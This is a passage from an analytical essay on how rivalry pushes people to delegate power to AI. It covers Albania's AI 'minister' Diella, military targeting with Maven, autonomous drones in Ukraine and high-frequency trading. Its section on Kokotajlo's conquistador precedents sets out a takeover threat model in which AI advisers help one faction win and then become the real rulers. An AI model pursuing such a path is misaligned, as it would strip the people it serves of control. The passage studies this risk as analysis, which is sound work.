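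These findings are compatible because they concern different recipients of power. A president belongs to one of the rival parties, while an independent judge is supposed to belong to neither. Conflict can therefore make politicians less willing to trust an agent their rivals control and more willing to trust one nobody controls. Epstein and O'Halloran found signs of both effects. When government was divided, Congress directed more authority to independent agencies, over which the president had less influence.

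The same reasoning suggests that a parliament will resist an AI system run by the office of a prime minister it distrusts, but might accept one that neither side could alter. The parties would first need good reason to believe the system was independent. They can study a judge's past rulings and watch whom she meets, but a change to an AI's instructions may leave no trace that the opposition can see.

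### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. According to TechBriefly (2025), the aim was to make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Rama also argued that Diella would make the government faster and more transparent (Fortune, 2025), and presented it as part of Albania's effort to join the European Union by 2030.

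Diella's appeal was similar to that of a podestà, because software has no relatives in the construction business to favour and will not need a job after the next election. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock* reports that Rama jokingly called Diella his daughter and contrasted its loyalty with the favouritism common in Balkan politics. But rival parties would not want an arbiter that is loyal to the prime minister.

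Only one side had accepted Diella. Opposition members banged on their tables and boycotted the vote on the new cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in a parliament of 140. Channels TV quotes an opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asking parliament, "Who will control Diella?" Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that a presidential decree made Rama legally responsible for the system, which addressed parliament during his speaking time. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en trama de licitaciones* (Pérez, 2026), a state agency had built it using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella was therefore like a podestà chosen and housed by one Genoese clan.

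Diella's actual authority seems to have been small. The Albanian constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, so the post was symbolic. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a later announcement from the government's Media and Information Agency, describes a planned procurement system in which Diella would have a larger role. It would compile a file on each company from more than 40 public registers and supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of budgets and the assessment of bids, but people would still make the final decision. In a separate agency announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister described bringing AI into procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year.

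If the government carries out this plan, Diella could gain much more real authority than formal authority. An official who signs a contract after software has written the specifications and assessed every bid may have little left to decide. The opposition would also find this authority harder to challenge than a ministerial title, because no power would have been formally transferred.

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the president's decrees about Diella. They argued that an algorithm in the cabinet undermined the separation of powers and could not take responsibility for its choices. The court rejected their request in October 2026, in effect because the government had not legally given Diella any power. The majority reasoned that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according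 to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that the court also held that the decrees had created no new ministry.

Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella. They suspected officials of steering public contracts to friendly companies and using threats and illegal tricks to exclude competitors. Startmag reports that the agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still under way a year after Diella's appointment. The government also faced a court case over the actress whose face and voice Diella uses. The corruption accusations concern the officials' own conduct,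 and nobody has shown that Diella favoured a bidder. But they weaken the case for treating Diella as an outsider, since its neutrality depends on the people who build and adjust it.

Diella is therefore poor evidence that rival parties will unite behind an AI arbiter. Rama could cite distrust of human officials as a reason to appoint it, but the rivalry between the parties led to resistance. Resistance is roughly what we would expect from Epstein and O'Halloran's findings for a system under the prime minister's control.

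### Inviting a stronger ally

An outsider can also gain power by helping one faction defeat another. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues from three European conquests that this can take little strength. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, hoping to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In 1519 he allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state and old enemy of the Aztecs, and he took refuge there after the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1520.

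By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local ones. The Spaniards still ended up ruling the whole region, including the allies who had done most of the fighting, which violated their treaties with those allies.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war there was ending. He took the emperor hostage, later allied with some of the Inca generals, and governed through puppet rulers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He too relied on local allies and exploited their conflicts.

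Kokotajlo argues that an AI might not need to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over the world. He thinks a modest advantage in technology and strategy might be enough if the AI could win over some people and use them against the rest. He imagines a war in which only one side has AI advisers. That side wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, relying on the people who obey them to put down those who rebel.

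He does not explain in detail how advisers would become rulers. The advisers might gain real authority the way targeting software can, while the commanders they advised kept formal authority, as Pizarro's puppet rulers did.

A faction might invite such an ally even if it understood the danger. Suppose a weak faction has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war alone and a 70 per cent chance with an AI's help, and regards rule by the AI as no worse than defeat. Even if the AI would betray it after 40 per cent of victories, the faction would end up in charge 42 per cent of the time, more than double its chance alone. It should accept any risk of betrayal below about 71 per cent. A strong faction whose chance of winning would rise only from 80 to 90 per cent should refuse if the risk is above about 11 per cent. The losing side is therefore the most likely to invite the AI, and everyone bears the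 consequences.

### Disease, disorder and chosen examples

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease explains the American conquests better than cunning or alliances. Smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés's war, and a plague was devastating the Inca empire when Pizarro arrived. An empire that loses most of its people may also lose the officials who pass on orders and the farmers who feed its army. It might then fall to an enemy it could otherwise have crushed.

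Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this objection and limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories of the subject. He also noted that plague played no part in Afonso's success. Even in the Americas, he argued, an empire that lost nine-tenths of its strength to disease would still have been far stronger than a few hundred invaders. If a force could defeat an enemy 10,000 times its size with help from disease, it could defeat one 1,000 times its size without that help.

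This calculation assumes that an empire's strength falls in proportion to its population, which his critics deny. If losing nine-tenths of the people destroys the chain of command, the empire may lose almost all its ability to fight. The order of events partly supports Kokotajlo, because Cortés had found allies and taken the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox spread. Disease may therefore have mattered more to the final victory than to the alliances that made it possible.

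Afonso's success supports the argument less than it first appears to. He wanted to hold ports rather than conquer whole empires, he received more reinforcements from home than the other two, and his ships were better than his opponents'. His success still shows that an outsider can gain a great deal without disease or a large army, but he gained a chain of ports, which is much less than control of a continent.

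Critics also question whether the technological advantage was small in the Americas, where people had no horses, steel armour or gunpowder. Kokotajlo replies that he doubts 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He concludes that the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century. This is plausible, but Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and nobody can test his hypothetical.

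If the objection about disorder is right and Pizarro could not have won without the Inca civil war, his conquest is weaker evidence that a small force could take over a peaceful and united world, but stronger evidence that internal conflict gives outsiders power. Divisions among the Incas created the confusion that helped him and made some generals willing to join him.

Choosing three successful conquerors could still exaggerate the danger. Kokotajlo answers that they all came from one small region in one short period, and that there was no long list of failed conquests alongside theirs. That is a fair reply about conquistadors, but most invited allies are of other kinds. French troops helped the American colonists defeat Britain and then went home. Bengal fared worse after 1757, when Mir Jafar, a commander in its ruler's army, secretly sided with the British East India Company. The company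 made him the new ruler and removed him three years later. It had its own army in Bengal and a large financial interest in staying, whereas France mainly wanted to weaken Britain.

### What an AI would share with a podestà or a conquistador

An AI could satisfy some of Genoa's rules more easily than a person could, because it has no relatives to marry into a clan and no reason to buy a house. But it has a developer and an operator, and a faction could try to influence either of them. The nearest equivalent of Genoa's rules would be to let neither side choose or adjust the system alone, and to let both inspect it. Albania's opposition had no such role in choosing, adjusting or inspecting Diella.

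A short term is easy to write into an AI's contract but may be harder to enforce. Genoa could replace its podestà every year because the city's offices and laws did not depend on one man. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors warn that an organisation that has rebuilt its procedures around an AI may find it very disruptive to remove. A new podestà was also a different person from another family. If the replacement for an AI is a newer version from the same developer, it may have the same loyalties and flaws.

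The podestà's reputation and the final audit gave him personal reasons to behave well. Fines and lost job offers would not obviously matter to an AI, although they could matter to the company that supplied it. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist quoted by Channels TV, sees accountability and control as the central problems when governments entrust decisions to machines. He also warns that treating a machine as unbiased would mean submitting to it. The Genoese, by contrast, assumed that their podestà could be corrupted, and they kept adding rules as they found new weaknesses.

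The podestà's weakness may be the hardest part of his position to reproduce with an AI. An AI that only monitored a ceasefire and announced who broke it would have this weakness, because it would need the injured side and its allies to act on the announcement. Rivals who made an AI strong enough to enforce peace by itself, for example by giving it control of both sides' weapons, would give up the safeguard that, on Greif's account, kept the podestà from becoming a dictator.

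Genoa was protected because the podestà's dependence on the Genoese lasted. He needed a clan on his side in every fight, and he needed the city to pay him at the end of his term. Cortés needed local warriors just as badly, but only until Tenochtitlán fell. Kokotajlo's imagined AI advisers would likewise depend on human followers to fight and keep order. If machines later took over those jobs, as in Forethought's scenarios for AI-enabled coups, the followers would lose their leverage over the advisers, regardless of what they had been promised.

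People might hope to turn rival AIs against each other before that happened. The conquistadors' opponents had similar opportunities, because the conquistadors fought each other. During Cortés's campaign in Mexico, Spain's governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Pizarro's men later fought a civil war.

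## Military automation

Military leaders often give rivalry as their reason for delegating to AI. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race, concluded that "speed wins", and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

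AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may also have meant coordination between offices, since the sentence comes from a passage about deploying software quickly. Either way, he was weighing the harm of falling behind against the expected harm of a disaster, as in the two-state game. He estimated neither, and named no level of danger at which the armed forces should slow down.

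His strategy starts with seven projects. Agent Network will develop AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, the steps between finding a target and attacking it. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technologists will look for new ways to fight with AI and against it. Other projects will improve simulations, support deterrence, and turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. The last two have little to do with combat: one will give three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading commercial models, and the other will use AI agents for administrative work.

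Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Unless a developer shares a model early, that leaves the military's testers less than a month to find its weaknesses. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of AI, a demand central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

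Hegseth says the United States already leads its adversaries and has combat data that no other military can replicate. But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that knows its rivals' strength takes more safety precautions the further ahead it is. His haste therefore makes more sense if the lead is small or he doubts it will last.

The strategy also makes parts of the Pentagon compete with each other. Officials will measure each AI system's use and its effect on missions, and will base funding mainly on the results. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose money. An officer might therefore delegate to AI to protect her budget, whatever she thinks of the foreign threat.

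China has similar ambitions. Its military, the People's Liberation Army, calls its goal "intelligentised" warfare, and the country's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for faster progress towards it. Outsiders know more about these plans than about how much authority Chinese commanders have given to AI.

The PLA has a reason to want AI regardless of American progress. Dennis Blasko, a former US military attaché in Beijing, has collected complaints from Chinese military newspapers that some officers cannot assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. AI could advise such officers. But the Communist Party insists on tight control of the army, and machines that acted by themselves might weaken that control.

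### Drones that lose their signal

In Ukraine, each army pushes the other towards autonomous drones by cutting the link between drones and their pilots. The pilot of a small attack drone watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio. Jammers drown out the signal with noise on the same frequencies. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone descends and trees, hills or buildings come between it and the pilot. If the link fails a few seconds before impact, the drone will probably miss unless it can finish the attack on its own.

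Terminal guidance software solves this problem. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software locks on to its image and steers the drone for the last stretch. The pilot still decides what to attack, so the Pentagon's directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous. But if the pilot's link to the drone fails and a civilian car then pulls up beside the target, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

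Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the number of drones an army uses for each hit from nearly seven to about 1.3. If a drone costs $500 without the software, the software saves money as long as it adds less than $2,000 to the price of each drone.

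Most of that value comes from enemy jamming. If weaker jamming allowed ordinary drones to hit their targets half the time, the same software would be worth only $250 per drone. Steering is delegated here because jamming stops a human pilot's commands from reaching the drone, even though she may steer just as well. It has little to do with deciding faster than the enemy.

Jamming encourages armies to let drones steer themselves, but finding targets automatically is harder, and enemy camouflage discourages armies from delegating that task. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

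Some drones may already attack without human guidance. An August report by Andrew Kramer of *The New York Times* describes a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. The report is included in the record of a 2026 congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. One report can't show how common such attacks are.

Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control despite jamming. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio noise doesn't affect the cable, and the pilot can call off the attack until the last moment. However, the spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive or flies a shorter distance. The cable can also snag on trees or break.

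Jamming gives an army a reason to change how it controls its drones, but the army could use fibre-optic cables instead of AI. The choice depends partly on how many pilots it has. A fibre-optic drone needs a pilot's attention from launch to impact, whereas better autonomy could eventually let one pilot manage several drones. A country short of soldiers might therefore prefer autonomy even if cables worked perfectly.

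### Choosing targets in Iran

Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), found that American forces mostly use AI to help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. The best-known example is Maven, the Palantir software that US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of the software. An operator selects a target that the AI has detected, compares nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result on surveillance feeds.

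According to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026), Maven takes in more than 179 data streams. The system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Mark Montgomery, the retired admiral and cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day in the war and striking most of them.

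Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, as saying that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It is unclear how much a person can learn about a target before approving it.

Suppose 100 officers each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets. They have 48 minutes for each target if there are 1,000 a day, but less than ten if there are 5,000. Unless the army hires more officers or gives them better ways to check, some of their real authority passes to the software. Manson says the ability to verify or cross-check targets is quietly eroding in this way.

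The war did not require them to work at that limit. Montgomery's figure is a fifth of what Manson says Maven could process, so the software could have kept up even if people had spent longer on each target. Commanders chose the pace, within the limits of their missiles, aircraft and staff.

Checking matters because the software makes mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may be much better, but an officer who has learned to trust the system in good conditions could easily trust it too much when visibility is poor.

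In 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each person in Gaza whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

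Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents take over two parts of targeting that older software left to people, which she calls initiative and interpretation. In her example, a commander thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent to find out which. The agent can decide which sensors to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports, and when it has enough evidence. It might settle on one truck because three cameras picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

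The commander can reject the answer, but the agent has already decided which evidence matters and what it means. To judge the answer independently, she would have to repeat much of the agent's work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this extra effort leads even a commander with plenty of time to check less. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations. She acknowledges that nobody outside the armed forces knows how far deployment has progressed.

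### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that the strike killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media said it killed 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026).

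The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence still listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a letter to Hegseth from a member of the U.S. Senate (2026), one analyst reportedly questioned that assessment as early as 2019. Military databases also carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war.

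The reports disagree about AI's role. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The senator's letter describes target lists the military drew up before the war. But the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reported that the school was on an AI-generated target list, while calling AI's role in the strike unclear.

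By mid-July, the Pentagon had published no findings that could settle the matter. Investigators had given their results to US Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further study. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not done the detailed review of satellite images and other intelligence that normally follows such a strike. The official said the separate investigation had replaced it.

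The published evidence does not show that AI mistook a school for a base. The false record already existed, and someone compiling a list from it by hand could have repeated the mistake. AI may still have contributed by leading commanders to expect more targets than their staff could check. Opinio Juris argues for examining the whole targeting system in this way, not just whether one program made an error.

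People had the authority to prevent the strike and, if CNN's sources are right, they had warnings. They failed to act on them because they were in a hurry. A rival can create that hurry, since the first hours of a war may be the best time to hit an enemy before it hides its forces. The same rush could have led to the same mistake in an army without AI. Lawfare compares the Minab strike with an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and argues that whether AI played a part is not the main problem.

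The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the error. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Hegseth in April that he had reportedly reduced the number of civilian-harm specialists at the military's combatant commands by more than 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and the specialists left the teams that develop targets. Although none of those jobs passed to AI, officers who approved targets after the cuts had fewer people to tell them something was wrong, which weakened their real authority over whatever the software proposed.

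The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts suggest more AI as a remedy. They want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This could strengthen human authority, because a school marked on a public map would be much easier to notice. However, it would work only if commanders took the flags more seriously than they took the earlier warnings.

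AI might also make targeting more careful in other ways, but the early evidence is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the United States began using AI in its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The rise may have had other causes. Researchers often cannot establish when an army used AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* says that the Pentagon, when asked about the reported use of AI in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, answered that it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used.

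### What slows armies down

The United States has automated its military much less than it would have if rivalry alone determined how much armies delegate. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He used autonomous drones as an example to identify eight bottlenecks that will slow the US military's adoption of AI. He found that drones still need a lot of involvement from their pilots. AI had made American airstrikes in Iran faster and more numerous, but it had not brought strategic success or changed how the United States fights.

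The barriers he describes include entrenched habits, slow political and bureaucratic procedures, and a weakened industrial base. He blames them on decades of American military superiority, which gave the armed forces little reason to change. He expects these barriers to remain high in peacetime and even in a limited war, because only a threat to the country's existence would remove them quickly. A total war against an opponent such as China would lower most of them, but by then it might be too late to build factories and retrain soldiers.

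Rivalry can even make military automation harder. The United States would need substitutes for Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones without relying on its main rival, and Steckler says these don't yet exist. A country on friendly terms with China could buy the parts.

Officers may also be reluctant to rely on AI they don't trust. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first. Accidents give officers good reason for caution. In a recent US Navy test mentioned by Tech Policy Press, a rogue drone capsized a tugboat. Hegseth's strategy is also a sign of reluctance, since he would have little need to tie budgets to the use of AI if every commander already felt that survival depended on it.

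Steckler wants the Pentagon to take more risks in buying and developing technology, but he warns against deep cuts to its testing because soldiers who see weapons fail will refuse to use them. On this view, both the sceptics and those who want to move fast should want better testing, although Hegseth's 30-day target for new models will make that harder.

American rules on autonomous weapons slow delegation without forbidding it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before deployment. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, so the rule restrains commanders less when they feel more threatened by an enemy.

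Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a measure in the House's 2026 defence bill that would address the directive's poor fit with targeting software. The measure would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influences" decisions about force, including systems that develop targets or suggest which weapon to use. It would thus cover AI with real authority as well as AI with formal authority.

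The Pentagon is also creating organisations that have an interest in more autonomy. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026) reports that Hegseth told Congress in April about plans for a new command dedicated to autonomous warfare. Its officers will presumably compete with the rest of the armed forces for money and missions, and they will do better if autonomous weapons spread.

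### What the public accepts

Voters might restrain delegation if they objected to it strongly enough. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and each group ranged from AI giving advice to AI acting alone.

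Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones, and it fell as the AI gained autonomy. In all nine countries, people gave the lowest rating to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who thought that machines should never make life-and-death decisions objected mainly to this fully autonomous weapon and were not broadly opposed to military AI.

The survey also suggests that fear of rivals is linked to support for military AI, but less closely than a good opinion of AI is. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy grow. Hawkish attitudes, such as believing that war is sometimes necessary, came second. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive.

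The researchers were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could reasonably worry most about an enemy having it when her own country does not. If so, warnings about AI might increase public support for a military AI race.

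These results are correlations, so they do not show that distrust of Russia changed anyone's mind about AI. The survey also took place before the Iran war and left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more experience of these weapons.

The survey's lethal uses included AI that identifies possible targets for future air strikes, which is close to what Maven does. Respondents found this more acceptable than a weapon that attacks by itself. Public opinion may therefore discourage governments from abolishing human approval but do much less to stop that approval from becoming a formality.

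### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement. Many of its members favour two sets of rules, one banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and another regulating the rest. The group works by consensus, so a single state that wants to avoid restrictions can block an agreement.

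Most states say they want rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In November 2025, a committee of the Assembly passed a similar resolution by 156 votes to 5, but this time the United States joined the opponents. Neither resolution is binding. A treaty without the strongest military powers might still discourage some countries from buying autonomous weapons, but it would not limit the armies most able to build them.

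China has sometimes sounded more willing than its rivals to accept a ban. In 2018, it said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to go beyond what people expected of them. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting such a ban.

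A separate series of international summits on military AI, called REAIM, has produced voluntary declarations. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed one in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. According to Reuters, only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its declaration. China and the United States did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

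Even a successful treaty might not affect targeting software. Davidovic notes that both the Geneva talks and the summits call for human judgement before or when an army deploys a weapon. An army can claim to comply if a person approves each strike. She argues that this judgement has little effect if an AI agent has already interpreted the evidence, but she rejects a ban on such agents as unrealistic.

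The United States and China, the two largest military powers, could also reach a narrower agreement with each other. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such discussions can at least help each side learn what the other means by human control, which the Geneva talks have not settled in more than a decade.

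### How much of this rivalry explains

The United States has used AI targeting against opponents with much weaker AI, such as Iran and the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Neither was close to overtaking Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, so a race with them cannot explain why the Pentagon built it. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 with the immediate purpose of analysing drone footage from the campaign against the Islamic State, because people could not keep up with the footage. However, the order that created the project also mentioned staying ahead of increasingly capable adversaries.

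The war with Iran could have encouraged delegation even without a race. Commanders who want to hit many targets before the enemy can hide them or shoot back will value fast software whether or not the enemy has any. Space War quotes a scholar who helps lead the Stop Killer Robots campaign as saying that the purpose of all these systems is to decide and move faster than the enemy.

Maven also has benefits that do not depend on conflict. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video described by ABC17 News that work now done in Maven used to take eight or nine separate systems. Any large organisation would like to combine its software in this way, or to have the chatbots that Hegseth wants to give to three million people.

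Better technology also helps explain the timing. Companies developed models such as Claude mainly for civilian customers, and the Pentagon could then add them to Maven. Steckler finds that software for intelligence and targeting has spread more easily than autonomous drones, which are harder to build and integrate. If rivalry with China were the main influence on where the military delegates, these drones should be among the first priorities, because they would matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. Technology and cost seem to have had more influence on where AI spread first, while rivalry affected how hard leaders pushed and how much risk they accepted.

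Ukraine provides stronger evidence that conflict causes delegation. Terminal guidance would be far less useful to Ukrainian pilots without Russian jamming, although it would still help where the ground blocks their signal. The effect of Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is harder to judge. The shortage would favour autonomy even if Russia had no AI, so it is not evidence of an AI race. But the war has killed and wounded soldiers and created a huge demand for more, so the shortage is one way conflict leads to delegation.

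Comparing Ukraine with the United States seems to support Steckler's view that only an existential threat removes most of the barriers. Ukraine has less money and a much smaller AI industry, yet it has used cheap semi-autonomous drones on a larger scale than the United States has. But the two countries differ in other ways too. Ukraine can test a new drone at the front within days, and it has been freer to use Chinese parts.

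An end to the fighting in Ukraine would help show how much military automation is due to conflict. Most of the jamming would stop, and armies would lose their main reason for letting a drone finish an attack by itself. They would still have a reason to automate video analysis, because they would have more footage than their analysts could watch.

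## Algorithmic trading

Competing traders have handed decisions to machines far more completely than armies have. As recently as the 1990s, people handled most financial transactions. Computers now handle nearly all of them in the main markets, and in the fastest trades a program buys or sells before anyone could intervene. Most of these programs follow fixed rules that people wrote, so they are simpler than the AI systems that now advise commanders. But they make decisions that people used to make, and they have done so for long enough that some have failed and regulators have responded.

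### A race for stale prices

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell a share, and earns the small gap between the two prices. Suppose one offers to sell a share for £10.00 on one exchange, and the price then jumps to £10.03 on another. Until the market maker withdraws its old offer, anyone can buy at £10.00 and resell at £10.03. The market maker sends a message to cancel, and its rivals send messages to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive succeeds. Traders call buying at the outdated price sniping, or latency arbitrage.

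These chances are common because many prices move together. In 2021, the same stocks traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues in the United States. When the price of S&P 500 futures (contracts that track the value of 500 large American companies) changes in Chicago, quotes for related funds and shares become stale around the world.

A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a change on a screen. A program that reacts in 10 millionths of a second is 20,000 times faster. Against such programs, a firm that required human approval would lose every race to accept a competitor's outdated offer or cancel its own. If nobody could react within a second, the firm could let a person set its prices.

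Rivalry explains why firms removed people from these split-second decisions altogether, but it explains only part of the automation. The move to electronic markets also made trading cheaper, which even a broker with no competitors would have welcomed.

### Why the race continues

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the profits from speed persist even when every firm is fast, because the way exchanges work keeps creating them. An exchange processes messages one by one, so even if ten firms with identical equipment see the same news at the same instant, it must put one of them first. They compared S&P 500 futures with a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, competition shortened the typical opportunity to profit from a gap between the two prices from 97 milliseconds to 7, but did not make these opportunities less profitable.

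Suppose two firms share stale quotes worth 100 a year, and a faster network costs 30. If neither buys it, each earns 50. If only one does, it earns 70 and its rival nothing. If both do, each earns 20. Each firm therefore earns more by buying, whatever its rival does, just as delegating was the better choice for each of the two states competing over a strait. The firms will face the same choice next year, when an even faster network is available. Traders have moved from ordinary cables to microwave links and from software to specialised chips. These later upgrades handed few new decisions to machines, since people had already stopped competing on speed.

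*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) measured the contest directly. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. The researchers obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about FTSE 350 shares over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

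NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) found about 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the average margin was 79 microseconds. The margins were so small that, in about 4 per cent of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers let the slower message win.

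Races made up about a fifth of all trading, though the average race was worth only about £2. They cost investors about £53 for every £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. Extrapolating from one exchange in 2015, they put the cost across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, so competition on speed left a large share of these decisions to the machines of a few owners. Those firms mostly took money from slower ones, which supplied 58 per cent of the out-of-date quotes that others traded against.

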